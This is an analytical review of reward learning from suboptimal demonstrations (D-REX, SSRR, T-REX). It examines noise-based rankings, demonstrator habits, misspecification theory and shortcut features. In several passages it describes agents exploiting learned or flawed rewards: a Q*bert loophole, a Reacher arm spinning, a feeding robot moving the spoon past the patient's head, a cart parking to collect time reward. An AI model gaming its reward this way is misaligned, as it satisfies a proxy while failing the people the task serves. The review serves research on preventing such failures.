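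Their theoretical support for proportionality is weak. They prove that the difference in return is at most $2|r|_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, that factor is 20,000, but no two returns can differ by more than 200. The bound is therefore uninformative once the policies differ by more than 0.01.

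In experiments, though, adding the distance loss raised the average HalfCheetah return from 1,898 to 4,956 and the Hopper return from 1,421 to 2,073. This is evidence that the size of a noise difference is useful, but not that a learner has to convert it into return through a sigmoid.

### Better data or a better loss?

SSRR differs from D-REX in both its noisy runs and its loss. To separate the effects of these two changes, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay generated noisy runs from three kinds of policy and applied both methods to each set. They tested the learned rewards on the training runs and on runs saved while a SAC agent trained on the true reward. The table shows the correlation between predicted and true returns, averaged over five datasets.

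| Source of the noisy runs | Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-AIRL | SSRR | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.970 |
| Noisy-AIRL | D-REX | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.199 |
| AIRL | SSRR | 0.917 | 0.813 | 0.615 |
| AIRL | D-REX | 0.895 | 0.797 | 0.335 |
| Cloned policy | SSRR | 0.883 | −0.050 | 0.649 |
| Cloned policy | D-REX | 0.845 | −0.023 | 0.621 |

On Hopper, the results depended almost entirely on the data. D-REX and SSRR both had correlations near zero when trained on runs from the cloned policy and at least 0.88 when trained on runs from Noisy-AIRL. With the Noisy-AIRL runs, D-REX's ranking loss did nearly as well as SSRR.

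Ant is the only task on which the loss made a large difference. With Noisy-AIRL's data, SSRR reached 0.970 and D-REX only 0.199. But D-REX did much better with runs from the cloned policy (0.621), almost matching SSRR on the same data. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay suggest the cloned policy's noisy runs may fit the ranking model better, but they do not test this. The distance between noise levels may therefore matter greatly in one combination of task and data but little in most others.

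The paper's introduction reports a correlation of 0.797 for D-REX on Hopper, but that figure is for D-REX with AIRL's data. Brown and colleagues designed D-REX to use a cloned policy, and the table lists −0.023 for that version. The introduction therefore makes D-REX look better on Hopper than the original version was in the experiment.

A learned reward can correlate highly with the true reward and still produce a poor policy. Cui and colleagues used the hand-chosen exponential curve to learn three rewards for HalfCheetah, then trained a policy on each. The rewards had correlations of 0.980, 0.983 and 0.987 with the true reward, but the policies' returns were 3,034, −397 and 3,500. In Ant, Chen and colleagues later generated bad runs in a different way and learned rewards with an average correlation of 0.941. The policy trained on the best of these rewards achieved 61% of the best demonstration's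 return.

### Results in simulation

For the main comparison, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay took demonstrations from partly trained SAC agents and trained policies on each method's learned reward. The percentages compare each policy's true return with that of the average demonstration.

| Task | Number of demonstrations | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | SSRR | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
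| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1,085 | 1,085 | 2,853 (263%) | 1,619 (149%) |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,130 | 1,253 | 3,298 (292%) | 1,574 (139%) |
| Ant | 10 | 1,157 | 1,202 | 3,944 (341%) | 2,185 (189%) |

SSRR beat both the best demonstration and D-REX in all three tasks. The Ant result is notable because T-REX had failed on that task, although the demonstrations and experimental set-up were different. In particular, the SSRR experiments did not end a run early when the robot fell.

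The introduction reports an improvement of 141% for Ant, but 3,944 is 241% more than 1,157. The paper's overall average improvement of 199% matches the table, so the 141% is probably a mistake.

A more serious problem is how the researchers chose the rewards. For each method, they learned five rewards and trained the policy on the one that correlated best with the true reward. The comparison with D-REX is fair in this respect, because both methods' rewards were chosen the same way. But a real user could not make this choice, just as they could not pick the best of three seeds for T-REX.

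Cui and colleagues criticised this choice and reported averages instead. Their SSRR policies averaged 1,149 in HalfCheetah, barely above the demonstration, from runs scoring 1,727, 2,419 and −699. In Hopper they averaged 1,917, clearly above the demonstrations but well below the published 3,298. Noisy-AIRL's policy averaged 1,873 in HalfCheetah, so some of SSRR's published improvement there may come from Noisy-AIRL, before any curve is fitted.

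Li and colleagues also obtained lower scores when they reran SSRR with PPO. SSRR averaged 1,991 in HalfCheetah, against 1,129 for the demonstration and 1,724 for D-REX, and 1,477 in Hopper, against 1,305 for the demonstrations and 1,316 for D-REX. It still scored highest in both tasks, but the spread between its runs (734 and 584) was larger than its lead over D-REX.

They could not get meaningful results from SSRR on Atari, for which the SSRR paper reports no policy scores. They suspect the cause is AIRL, which has a poor record on these games. The simulated evidence for SSRR is therefore limited to locomotion tasks. Cui and colleagues point out that the goal in these tasks is always to run faster and that extrapolation is comparatively easy.

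### A robot playing table tennis

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay also tested SSRR on a physical seven-joint robot arm. A machine fed it table-tennis balls at a fixed speed and angle, and the aim was to return them with topspin, which makes the ball drop sharply after crossing the net. The researchers gave five demonstrations by moving the arm by hand. These strikes were slow, had little spin and narrowly cleared the net.

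Unlike in the simulations, the researchers added smooth random disturbances to the joints' speed commands, because replacing a command with a random one would have made the arm jerk. They used nine noise levels, from zero to eight disturbances, and performance fell clearly between the first level and the last.

The SSRR policy returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrator on average (162 pixels per second against 123). The abstract also reports 40% more topspin. The paper measured spin by the ball's downward acceleration, which increased by only 14%, from 319 to 364 pixels per second squared. Gravity causes part of that acceleration, so the contribution of spin alone could have grown by 40%, but the paper does not show this calculation.

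The differences in speed and acceleration were statistically significant, but the comparison was between only ten successful SSRR strikes and the five demonstrations. The SSRR policy succeeded in 75% of its attempts, compared with 20% for AIRL's policy. The robot hit the ball faster and with more spin than its demonstrator, but it seems to have been less reliable at returning it, since all the demonstrations had cleared the net.

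## When added noise does not resemble the demonstrator's real errors

D-REX and SSRR infer the reward from mistakes that they create by adding random actions. If the demonstrator's own mistakes are of a different kind, the inferred reward may not penalize them, or may even favor them.

### Three assumptions

The step from noisy runs to a reward depends on three assumptions:

- The clone earns a higher return without noise than with it.
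- If a feature becomes rarer as noise increases, the demonstrator wanted it.
- If a feature is equally common at every noise level, it does not matter.

Brown and colleagues measured the clone's return at each noise level, which tests only whether noise makes the clone worse. They describe the two assumptions about features as only likely, and support them with intuition. SSRR makes the same assumptions, because its curve assigns lower targets to noisier runs.

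The assumptions about features can fail even when noise lowers the return. A return adds up many features, and noise can remove a bad habit while also destroying most of the progress. The total falls, so the ranking is correct, but the learner cannot infer from it that the habit was harmful.

### A habit that disappears with noise

Suppose the demonstrator drives the cart well but always knocks one door near the far end of the corridor, and the clone copies this habit. The table shows the clone's average results at three noise levels. The true reward is still +1 per metre and −3 per knock.

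| Noise | Metres | Knocks | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 5 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| High | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The true return falls as noise rises, so D-REX ranks the three levels correctly. Knocks fall too, because a noisy cart often gets stuck before it reaches the door. For the weights $w_m$ and $w_k$, the ranking requires

$$5w_m + 0.6w_k > 0,\qquad 4w_m + 0.4w_k > 0,\qquad 9w_m + w_k > 0.$$

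The true weights, 1 and −3, meet all three conditions, so the ranking does not rule them out. But if a linear reward starts with both weights at zero, each training step adds positive multiples of (5, 0.6), (4, 0.4) and (9, 1) to them. The weight on knocks therefore becomes positive, at 0.10 to 0.12 times the weight on metres. With a weight of 1 on metres, the total ranking loss is also lower for a bonus of 0.1 per knock (0.02) than for the true penalty of 3 per knock (0.10).

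Suppose the corridor has four doors ajar and knocking them does not shorten the distance a cart drives. A cart trained on the learned reward drives 10 metres and knocks all four. Its true return is −2, lower than the demonstrator's 7 and even the returns of the noisiest runs. Measuring knocks per metre would not solve the problem, because that rate also falls as noise increases, from 0.1 to 0.08 to 0.

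T-REX's tolerance of about 15% wrong pairs, which Brown and colleagues measured, is no help here, since every pair is in the right order.

A habit can also be equally common at every noise level. Suppose the door is right beside the starting point, so the cart knocks it once in every run. The runs then have 10, 5 and 1 metres with one knock each, and true returns of 7, 2 and −2. The ranking is again correct, but the runs differ only in metres, so the weight on knocks stays at zero. As with strict IRL, training then doesn't reward the cart for avoiding doors.

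### Slips and habits

Whether noise makes a mistake more or less common depends on how often the demonstrator makes it. Suppose the clone takes a certain action in a certain state with probability $f$. With noise level ε and $|A|$ possible actions, the probability becomes

$$f_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)f + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}.$$

Noise therefore makes an action rarer if the clone takes it more often than chance ($f > 1/|A|$), and more common if the clone takes it less often than chance. The true reward does not affect the direction of this change.

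With four actions, an occasional wrong turn that the clone takes 5% of the time becomes more common as noise increases, reaching 25% at ε = 1, so D-REX's rankings provide evidence that the turn is bad. A habitual wrong turn that the clone takes 90% of the time falls to 25% at full noise, so the rankings make it look good.

Within a single state, comparing noise levels favours whatever the demonstrator usually does, much as imitation would. D-REX can go beyond imitation because random actions also change what happens next. For example, the noisy cart slows down and covers less ground, so the learner learns to reward distance.

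### Five sources of error

*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (SSRR) cites a 1995 workshop paper by Kaiser, Friedrich and Dillmann that identified five sources of suboptimality in human demonstrations: unnecessary actions, incorrect actions, unmotivated actions, demonstrations that cover too few situations, and a wrong intention. SSRR does not examine how noise affects each one, but the cart gives some idea.

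**Unnecessary actions.** If the demonstrator's steering wobbles slightly, noise adds more wobble, and D-REX can learn that wobbling is bad. But suppose the demonstrator pointlessly stops for 20 steps before each door. With four actions and 10% noise, the clone executes its chosen action with probability 0.925 at each step, so only 21% of stops are uninterrupted. Uninterrupted stops become rarer as noise rises, so D-REX will tend to reward them.

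The effect of added noise on incorrect actions depends on whether they are occasional slips or habits. Noise makes slips more frequent, which exposes them as errors, although the clone might have averaged them out anyway. Habitual errors become less frequent as noise is added, so they look like good actions.

On one reading, unmotivated actions are those whose reason is missing from the recorded state. For example, the demonstrator may brake because someone is crossing the corridor, while the recording includes only the cart's position. The clone then sometimes brakes at that spot when nobody is there. Noise interrupts the braking, so braking looks desirable. Additional noisy runs would not reveal the real reason, because the person does not appear in the data.

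Noise is more useful when the demonstrations cover too few situations, because it takes the cart to new places. But the cart reaches those places only in noisy runs, so D-REX tends to give them low reward. Suppose a side passage leads to the far end of the corridor without passing any doors. Noise occasionally pushes the cart into the passage, where the clone has no examples to follow and gets stuck. D-REX then learns to avoid the passage, even though it is the better route.

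**The demonstrator may have the wrong goal**, such as delivering a parcel to room 12 instead of room 21. Adding noise makes the cart reach room 12 less often, so D-REX learns to reward going there, and better optimisation makes the wrong delivery more reliable. Brown and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the demonstrator is trying to maximise the true reward, even if unsuccessfully. That assumption does not exclude the other four cases.

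### Untried strategies and decisive choices

Noise is also unlikely to reveal a good strategy that the demonstrator never tries. Suppose the cart could open a gate to a shortcut by taking ten particular actions in a row, with four actions to choose from at each step. A random sequence of ten actions has about a one-in-a-million chance of being correct. In 100 runs of 1,000 steps, the chance of opening the gate even once is below 10%, even if every action is random. The gate stays shut at almost every noise level, so the ranking contains no information about the value of opening it.

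A different problem arises when one choice decides most of the return. Suppose one of four actions at the start of the corridor earns a bonus of 20 points, but the demonstrator never takes it. At noise level ε, the clone takes it with probability ε/4. If the cart covers 10, 5 and 1 metres at noise levels 0, 0.5 and 1, and there are no knocks, its average returns are:

- 10 + 0 = 10
- 5 + 2.5 = 7.5
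- 1 + 5 = 6

Noise still lowers the average return, so the ranking by noise level is correct. But the bonus becomes more common as noise rises, so a linear reward trained on these averages gives the bonus a negative weight. The trained cart then avoids an action worth twice as much as the whole drive. If the bonus were 100 points, the average returns would rise with noise, from 10 to 17.5 to 26, and the ranking would be backwards.

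Brown and colleagues cannot detect this problem by counting wrong actions, because a clone that chooses correctly in 999 out of 1,000 states scores almost perfectly, even if the result depends on the one state where it chooses wrongly.

If the demonstrator does take the bonus, noise makes the clone miss it more often, and D-REX can learn that the bonus is good. The evidence is still thin if the reward network trains on short snippets, because a 50-step snippet from a 1,000-step run has about a 5% chance of including any particular step.

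### How people's errors differ from random ones

Most of the demonstrators in the D-REX and SSRR experiments were partly trained reinforcement learning agents, which choose actions partly at random, especially early in training. Some of their mistakes may therefore resemble the noise that the methods add, whereas people make mistakes for other reasons.

*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) lists several causes of error in human demonstrations, including physically demanding tasks, inattention, delays in the remote-control interface and difficulty working out which control does what. Some of these errors, such as pressing the wrong joystick button, are probably close to random. But a constant delay makes the person turn late every time, and a policy cloned from those demonstrations would learn to turn late too.

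People may also share habits. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) collected demonstrations for *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. They trained one cloned policy on all the recordings. The players generally did not allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off-centre.

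Collecting more demonstrations from such players would not average out the mistake, and adding noise could make the correction look bad. If the players fire the upward engine less often than a random policy would, noise increases its use, so D-REX may associate upward thrust with poor play.

Other work also suggests that results from artificial demonstrators may not carry over to people. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) examines how learning from human data can differ substantially from learning from data from trained agents. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* reports a large difference in Lunar Lander between several methods trained on demonstrations from a suboptimal PPO agent and the same methods trained on demonstrations from non-expert people. The table shows average true returns, which for the learned policies are averaged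 over three random seeds.

| | Agent demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out demonstrations | 113 | 173 |
| Behavioural cloning | 164 | −75 |
| GAIL | 256 | −254 |
| AIRL | −416 | −197 |
| T-REX | −171 | −569 |
| T-REX with hand-made features | 195 | −310 |
| MinSubFI (the paper's own method, online version) | 268 | 193 |

T-REX with hand-designed features, such as the lander's position, speed and angle, far outperformed the average agent demonstration. When it learned from human demonstrations, it did far worse than the players, although their average return was higher than the agent's. According to the paper, human demonstrations often have several distinct patterns and irregular noise.

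Cloning and GAIL also got much worse, so this result does not show that ranking methods are especially sensitive to human errors. It also does not test rankings produced by adding noise, because the experiment did not include D-REX. Still, the cloning result is a bad sign for D-REX, which needs a clone good enough that adding noise makes it worse.

Researchers have also applied noise rankings to human demonstrations. In SSRR's table-tennis test, for example, the robot improved on a person's strikes. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) adapts D-REX to pre-train on human demonstrations. It produces the noisy runs in a learned simulation of the environment. It also ranks every human demonstration above every run by the clone, so a human habit that the clone copies imperfectly would again look desirable.

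These studies do not isolate the effect of habitual errors. A more direct test would give an artificial demonstrator a known bias, train D-REX or SSRR on its demonstrations, and check whether the learned reward penalises the biased behaviour. The main experiments in the D-REX and SSRR papers do not include this test. Hong and colleagues created demonstrators that would suit it, though for a different purpose, including some that misjudge how strongly the lander's engines respond.

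### Why behaviour cannot separate habits from preferences

A demonstrator who bumps a door may be steering badly or may want to bump it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot show whether an action was a mistake or intended. They model a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. A learner observes only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

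For any policy and any reward, some planner maps the reward to the policy, because a planner can output that policy whatever the reward is. Even perfect knowledge of the policy therefore does not rule out any reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme explanations that fit any deterministic policy equally well:

- The person has no preferences and simply follows the policy.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions they take and chooses them rationally.
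- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions and always chooses the worst option.

Neither observing people in more environments nor preferring the simplest explanation necessarily solves the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They argue that the extreme explanations are among the simplest, and that reversing both the planner and the reward in any sensible explanation produces another of about the same complexity. This part of the argument is only semi-formal because program length depends on the programming language.

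They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about the person's reward or planner, which observation cannot supply. Brown and colleagues cite this result in the D-REX paper and present rankings as a source of additional information. A person's ranking does add information about what that person wants, but D-REX's noise ranking does not, because D-REX generates it from the cloned policy.

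Suppose two demonstrators always knock the same door. One dislikes knocking doors but steers badly, and the other enjoys knocking them. They behave identically, so D-REX produces the same clone, noisy runs and ranking for both. Generating more noisy runs provides more information about the corridor but doesn't help identify which demonstrator supplied the recordings.

The assumption that noise makes behaviour worse is a useful normative one. Like any ranking, it rules out a reward of zero everywhere. It also rules out the reverse of the true reward, under which noise would improve the cart's return. But it does not rule out a reward for knocking doors, because distance accounts for most of the return.

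### What happens if the model of the demonstrator is wrong

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) is a theoretical study of how much IRL suffers when its assumptions about the demonstrator are inaccurate. It covers several standard models of the demonstrator, including optimal behaviour and *Boltzmann rationality*. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving optimally afterwards. Here β controls how consistently the demonstrator picks better actions, and is different from the β in the D-REX derivation.

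Suppose a learner assumes Boltzmann rationality but the demonstrator behaves differently. Skalse and Abate prove that the learned reward still has the correct optimal policies if the optimal actions are the demonstrator's most likely ones in every state. Occasional slips meet this condition, but a habitual error, such as knocking a door, does not. The theorem also requires every action to have positive probability, although Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms could do without this requirement.

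The result assumes unlimited data, so more recordings of the same habit would not help. A learner that assumes fully optimal behaviour is even less robust. Skalse and Abate prove that it tolerates no deviation if it must recover exactly the correct optimal policies.

These theorems do not apply directly to D-REX, which learns from a ranking rather than from a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. But the same distinction between slips and habits is relevant to both. A clone can choose the best action more often than chance on average, as Brown and colleagues' derivation requires, and still choose wrongly every time at one door. The ranking can then be correct even though Skalse and Abate's condition fails.

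An approximately correct demonstrator model may be good enough in practice. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a wide class of demonstrator models to tolerate a given error. It separately analyses small changes to the observed policy.

Hong and colleagues ask how far the learned reward can be from the true one when the model of the demonstrator is almost right. They measure the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They first show that, with continuous actions, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the model in every state and still produce data that lead to a very large reward error. However, their proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions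 that appear in the data, and they consider such a change unlikely in practice.

Their second result is more encouraging. Let θ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the learned ones. Under an additional condition, the expected squared error satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb E_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

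where $\pi$ is the demonstrator's real policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the learner's model of it, and the average is over the states that the demonstrator visits. The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that the demonstrator's choices respond smoothly and consistently to changes in the reward. The constant $c$ measures how strongly they do so.

Hong and colleagues tested this relationship in grid mazes and Lunar Lander. They simulated demonstrators who underestimated randomness, undervalued future rewards, misjudged the engines or had not finished learning. They also used the cloned human policy. In each case, the learned reward became more accurate as the model matched the demonstrator's behaviour more closely.

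This is less reassuring for rare habits, because the condition must hold with the same positive $c$ in every state. Far from any door, the cart's steering may not depend on the penalty for knocking at all. If so, no positive $c$ satisfies the condition and the bound does not apply. The experiments avoided this difficulty because the reward had only one unknown parameter. In Lunar Lander, for example, that parameter was the pad's horizontal position, which matters for much of the flight.

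### When exposing the right features is enough

A good reply to these objections is that noise does not need to imitate the demonstrator's errors, only to produce runs whose differences reveal which features are good and bad. In the D-REX paper, each correct comparison limits the possible reward weights, whatever produced the worse run.

The cart shows how this can work. Suppose noise makes it swerve into other doors while it keeps moving:

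| Noise | Metres | Knocks | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 8 | 3 | −1 |
| High | 5 | 4 | −7 |

The differences between the runs are now (2, −2), (3, −1) and (5, −3). Training a linear reward from zero therefore gives metres a positive weight and knocks a negative one. The learned penalty for a knock is equivalent to between a third of a metre and one metre, when it should be three. But the cart can avoid doors in this corridor without losing distance, so after training it drives 10 metres and knocks none. It scores 10 points to the demonstrator's 7, even though the random swerves don't resemble the demonstrator's habit.

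For this to work, noise must cause more knocks than it prevents. In the earlier example, noise mostly prevented knocks by stopping the cart before it reached the door. The same type of noise can correct a habit in one corridor and reinforce it in another. The learner cannot distinguish these outcomes because it has no information about whether knocks are bad.

The reply is strongest when noise worsens the demonstrator's main fault, such as moving slowly or falling over. This is the case in much of the locomotion evidence. It also helps that the learned reward need not match the demonstrator's real preferences. Skalse and Abate point out that when the aim is imitation, a reward only needs to help produce good behaviour.

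Amin and Singh showed that a learner can resolve the ambiguity about the reward from fairly few demonstrations if it can observe them in environments that respond differently to actions. In a further argument based on this result, Brown and colleagues suggest that adding noise is an efficient way to approximate such demonstrations.

The comparison has a weakness, because a demonstrator would adapt to a new environment and the clone does not. Someone who dislikes knocking into doors and knows that the steering is unreliable would keep to the far side of the corridor, revealing that preference. The clone follows its usual path, and the noise pushes it off course.

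Using a neural network for the reward can also remove the benefit. The linear reward above has a single weight for all knocks, so the penalty it learns from the random knocks also applies to the habitual one. A network that can distinguish the doors could achieve a lower loss by rewarding the knock that appears in every clean run and penalising knocks on the other doors. The trained cart would then avoid the other doors but still hit the one the demonstrator always hit.

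## Shortcut features and the optimisation of a wrong reward

A learned reward can order every training pair correctly for the wrong reason, even if the demonstrator has no bad habits. Better runs usually differ from worse ones in several ways, and only some of those differences matter. A *shortcut feature* predicts the ranking in the training data without being part of the true reward. It does no harm as long as it rises and falls with the true reward. But policy search tries behaviour that no recording contains, and it may find behaviour that scores highly on the shortcut feature but poorly on the true reward.

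*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion". It gives a related example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right, so agents could confuse running right with getting the coin.

Suppose the cart now drives down a very long corridor, where knocking a door ends the run and the true reward is +1 per metre. Even a careful driver has a 10% chance of a knock in each metre. Three recorded drives cover 10, 6 and 2 metres at half a metre per second, so they last 20, 12 and 4 seconds. A reward for metres and a reward for seconds both rank the drives correctly. In every pair, the better drive has two extra seconds for each extra metre, so if a linear reward is trained on whole drives with its weights starting at zero, its weight on a second will be twice its weight on a metre.

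A far smaller error would still ruin the policy. Suppose the learned reward is 1 per metre plus 0.02 per second, and the simulator stops every run after 1,000 seconds. A cart that keeps driving covers 10 metres on average before a knock and earns 10.4. A cart that parks at the start earns 20. The trained cart therefore parks, and its true return is zero. Any per-second reward above about 0.01 has this effect.

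### Survival time

Staying alive is the most common shortcut in the Atari experiments, because a player who survives longer usually scores more. The sigmoid in T-REX and D-REX gives a positive reward for every extra step, and comparisons between snippets of equal length cannot determine how large that reward should be.

The baseline agents that Brown and colleagues trained on +1 per time step test whether such a bonus could explain D-REX's results.

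| Game | Best demonstration | +1 per step | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 5,584 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 69 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 0 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 17,074 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 1 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 624 | 1,123 |

D-REX scored higher than the constant reward in every game except Pong. But in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, the constant reward achieved about three quarters of D-REX's score without using the demonstrations. Most of D-REX's lead over the demonstrator in these games could therefore come from surviving longer.

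Enduro and Seaquest look like better evidence for the noise ranking, because D-REX succeeded on them even though a reward for survival was not enough. Some of that success may have come from the idle runs that Brown and colleagues ranked last, which directly train the learned reward to score doing nothing poorly. Training D-REX on these two games without the idle runs would show how much the noise ranking contributed on its own.

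The locomotion tasks have the same shortcut if a run ends when the robot falls. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay explain in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that a run's return is then almost a linear function of its length, so returns under any positive constant reward would correlate almost perfectly with the true returns. Suppose three runs last 100, 300 and 900 steps and earn an average of 2.0, 2.4 and 2.2 per step. Their returns are 200, 720 and 1,980, and the correlation between return and length is 0.999.

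The constant reward would produce a reasonable policy in Hopper. The robot cannot stand still or hop backwards, so it would learn to hop forward to keep the episode from ending. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay considered this an unintended shortcut, of little use for judging which algorithm was better. They therefore disabled early termination in Hopper and Ant for every method they compared, during both training and evaluation.

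Their reasoning also weakens some of the evidence from plots of predicted against true returns. In the Bayesian REX paper, Brown and colleagues report that four partly trained agents on Beam Rider scored 481, 703, 1,829 and 2,587, with average run lengths of 1,373, 1,413, 2,390 and 2,965 steps. Length and score have a correlation of 0.997 across these four agents, so the returns predicted by a reward of +1 per step would correlate almost perfectly with the true returns. To rule out survival as the explanation, a test needs runs of equal length but different quality, or long runs that score badly.

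### What the agents found in Pong and Q\*bert

The rules of Pong may explain why T-REX's learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. All twelve demonstrations were losses, with an average score of −15.6 and a best of −6.

If a losing player wins $k$ points, the score is $k-21$ and the game lasts $21+k$ points. Among losing games, a better score therefore always goes with a longer game. For example, a score of −21 takes 21 points and a score of −6 takes 36. Among winning games the relationship reverses, and a 21–0 win takes only 21 points. A reward for length fits all the demonstrations but is highest for a close game. One would expect such a reward to produce the T-REX agent's average score of −2, although the length of individual rallies also matters.

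D-REX's Pong agent scored about 4 points lower than the agent that received +1 per step. This gap is small compared with the standard deviation of D-REX's scores (9.8), so it may be due to chance, but at best the ranking added nothing useful in this game.

By contrast, Brown and colleagues' T-REX reward for Q\*bert extrapolated poorly, yet the agent scored about 40 times as much as the best demonstration by using its Coily trick, which appears in none of the demonstrations. D-REX's agent also relied on a loophole.

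If the demonstrator intended to get as many points as possible, the trick achieves that. But the score is evidence that the method recovered this intent only if the learned reward led the agent to the points. That seems doubtful, because even the constant reward led to 20 times the best demonstration's score. Surviving and scoring happen to go together in Q\*bert, so an agent that pursues one can achieve the other by accident.

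A fairer test would be to remove the exploit from the game and check whether the ranking methods still beat the constant reward. Until then, the Q\*bert scores mostly measure how well PPO explores.

### High test accuracy and poor policies

The Atari results don't show whether better labels or more data would solve the problem. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this under much more favourable conditions. They trained an expert on the true reward, then added noise to the expert, as D-REX does to its clone, at levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They used the true returns to label the pairs, so every pair was ranked correctly.

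The three main tasks were Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target, and two simulated care tasks, in which a robot feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. The largest dataset contained all 52,326 possible pairs from 324 runs, and the test set contained 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs. A reward network with two hidden layers was trained on the pairs, and a policy was then trained on the network's output for a million steps.

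Tien and colleagues looked for *reward misidentification*, where a learned reward has a low test error but produces a bad policy. To rule out a failure of reinforcement learning, which can also produce a bad policy, they checked whether the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than a policy trained on the true reward. In the table, "own" is the policy trained on the learned reward and "reference" is the policy trained on the true one. Returns are averages over three seeds.

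| Task | Test accuracy | Learned return (own / reference) | True return (own / reference) | Success rate (own / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher return to the policy trained on it than to the reference policy, although the reference policy was far better. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimised the learned reward successfully, but that reward was wrong.

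In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The learned reward correctly ranked runs with a folded arm below runs that reached the target. But in the training data, states with high reward also tended slightly to have high joint speeds, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. That weight hardly mattered at the recorded speeds, but it became decisive because the trained arm spun so much faster.

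The feeding robot shows a different kind of shortcut. Let $d$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward includes a penalty for distance, $-|d|$. Most recorded runs approached from the front, where $d$ is negative and $-|d|$ equals $d$. The network learned something close to $d$ itself, which keeps rising after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot tried to move the spoon past the patient's head. Removing irrelevant features cannot fix this shortcut, because the network used a relevant feature wrongly.

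More data did not reliably help. As the number of pairs rose from 780 to 52,326, the success rate rose from 6% to 60% in feeding but never exceeded 1.3% in itch scratching. The true return in Reacher fell from −13.3 to −42.7, even as test accuracy improved.

The results were different on HalfCheetah, where the reward learned from the two larger datasets was roughly right, since it scored the reference policy about as highly as the policy trained on it, or higher. The trained policies still fell short of the reference policy, which Tien and colleagues attribute mainly to reinforcement learning. They explain the better reward by the task's simplicity, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input. This matters for judging D-REX and SSRR, because much of their evidence comes from locomotion tasks of this kind.

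### What makes a shortcut more likely

Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs, the network and the labels to find out what makes misidentification worse:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** Removing features that play no part in the true reward, such as joint angles, greatly improved the Reacher policy. The more of them remained, the worse it performed. In feeding, their removal did not help, for the reason given above.
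- **Network size.** A larger network did not reliably produce a better policy. In one comparison, it brought the reward closer to the true one on the training states but further from it on the states that the policy visited.
- **Wrong labels.** Simulated users who made errors led to much worse policies, while test accuracy stayed high. One user chose at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, which mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs.
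- **Missing inputs.** When the reward network for feeding could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the contents. It succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the network had all the relevant inputs.

The result on wrong labels contrasts with T-REX's tolerance of about 15% wrongly ranked pairs in Hopper. The difference may be due to the tasks, since moving forward accounts for most of the return in Hopper, whereas a feeding robot has to satisfy several conditions at once. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

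A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of feeding attempts even when it could not observe the food. The network therefore needed the missing inputs to learn the right reward, even though a policy could perform the task without them. The same problem could arise for T-REX and D-REX on Atari, where the experimenters masked parts of the screen. Masking the score removes an obvious shortcut, but masking something that matters for good play, such as Seaquest's oxygen meter, may lead the network to rely on a different shortcut.

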